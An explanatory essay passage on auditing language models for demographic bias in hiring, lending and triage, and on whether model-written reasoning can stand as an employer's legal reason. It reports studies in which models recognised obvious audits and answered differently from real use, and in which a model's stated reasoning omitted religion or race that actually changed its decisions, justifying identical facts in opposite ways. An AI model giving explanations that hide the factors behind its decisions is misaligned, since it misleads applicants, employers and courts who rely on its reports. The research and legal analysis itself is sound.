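In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) are more sceptical about demographic effects. They fixed their main test before collecting data, then sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and when they compared two otherwise identical applications side by side, they declared a tie whether the applicants differed in race or in a hobby. Such a tie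 is weak evidence about how a model treats real applicants, who never submit identical CVs.

The same model can give different results under different instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap when Gao and colleagues required a one-word answer, but favoured women by 2.9 points when Arcuschin and colleagues let it reason before answering about a software job. The studies used different CVs and jobs, so the instructions may not be the only cause. An employer therefore learns little from a published audit of its model unless the audit used similar instructions, documents and jobs.

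### A model's explanation as the employer's reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer could keep that text as a record of why it rejected an applicant. In a *McDonnell Douglas* case, "too little experience of industrial wiring" would count as the employer's legitimate reason. But the reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what affected the decision.

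Arcuschin and colleagues tested this by checking the reasoning in pairs where the decision changed. They counted an attribute as unmentioned if the model cited it as a factor in at most 30 per cent of those pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. Either explanation would look legitimate on its own, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing the two.

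On one race-related attribute, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes wrote that an applicant "adds diversity value", which a rejected applicant could quote as direct evidence of a racial reason. In lending, it described race-related facts as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention of race, so their results can omit a model that repeatedly describes race as irrelevant, even if race still affects its decisions.

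A model's explanation may still meet the employer's light burden in an American court. A claimant with access to the model could then resubmit her application under a man's name. If that version gets an interview, she has strong evidence that the stated reason was incomplete. But courts infer intent from a false reason because people who lie usually have something to hide, and an employer that passed on the model's text in good faith has not lied. Her test would be more useful in Britain, where direct discrimination does not require intent.

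Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily make the explanation more reliable. In an experiment with 528 people, also described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, participants screened CVs with help from simulated models biased towards certain races. They followed the models' recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking models for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and made it worse in some models.

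An employer would have a better record of its reasons if it used the language model only to extract facts, such as licences held and years of wiring experience, and then applied a written rule to them. An auditor would again have a list of features to examine. The auditor would still need paired tests if the list included judgements such as "communicates clearly", because a model may rate the same covering letter differently under another name.
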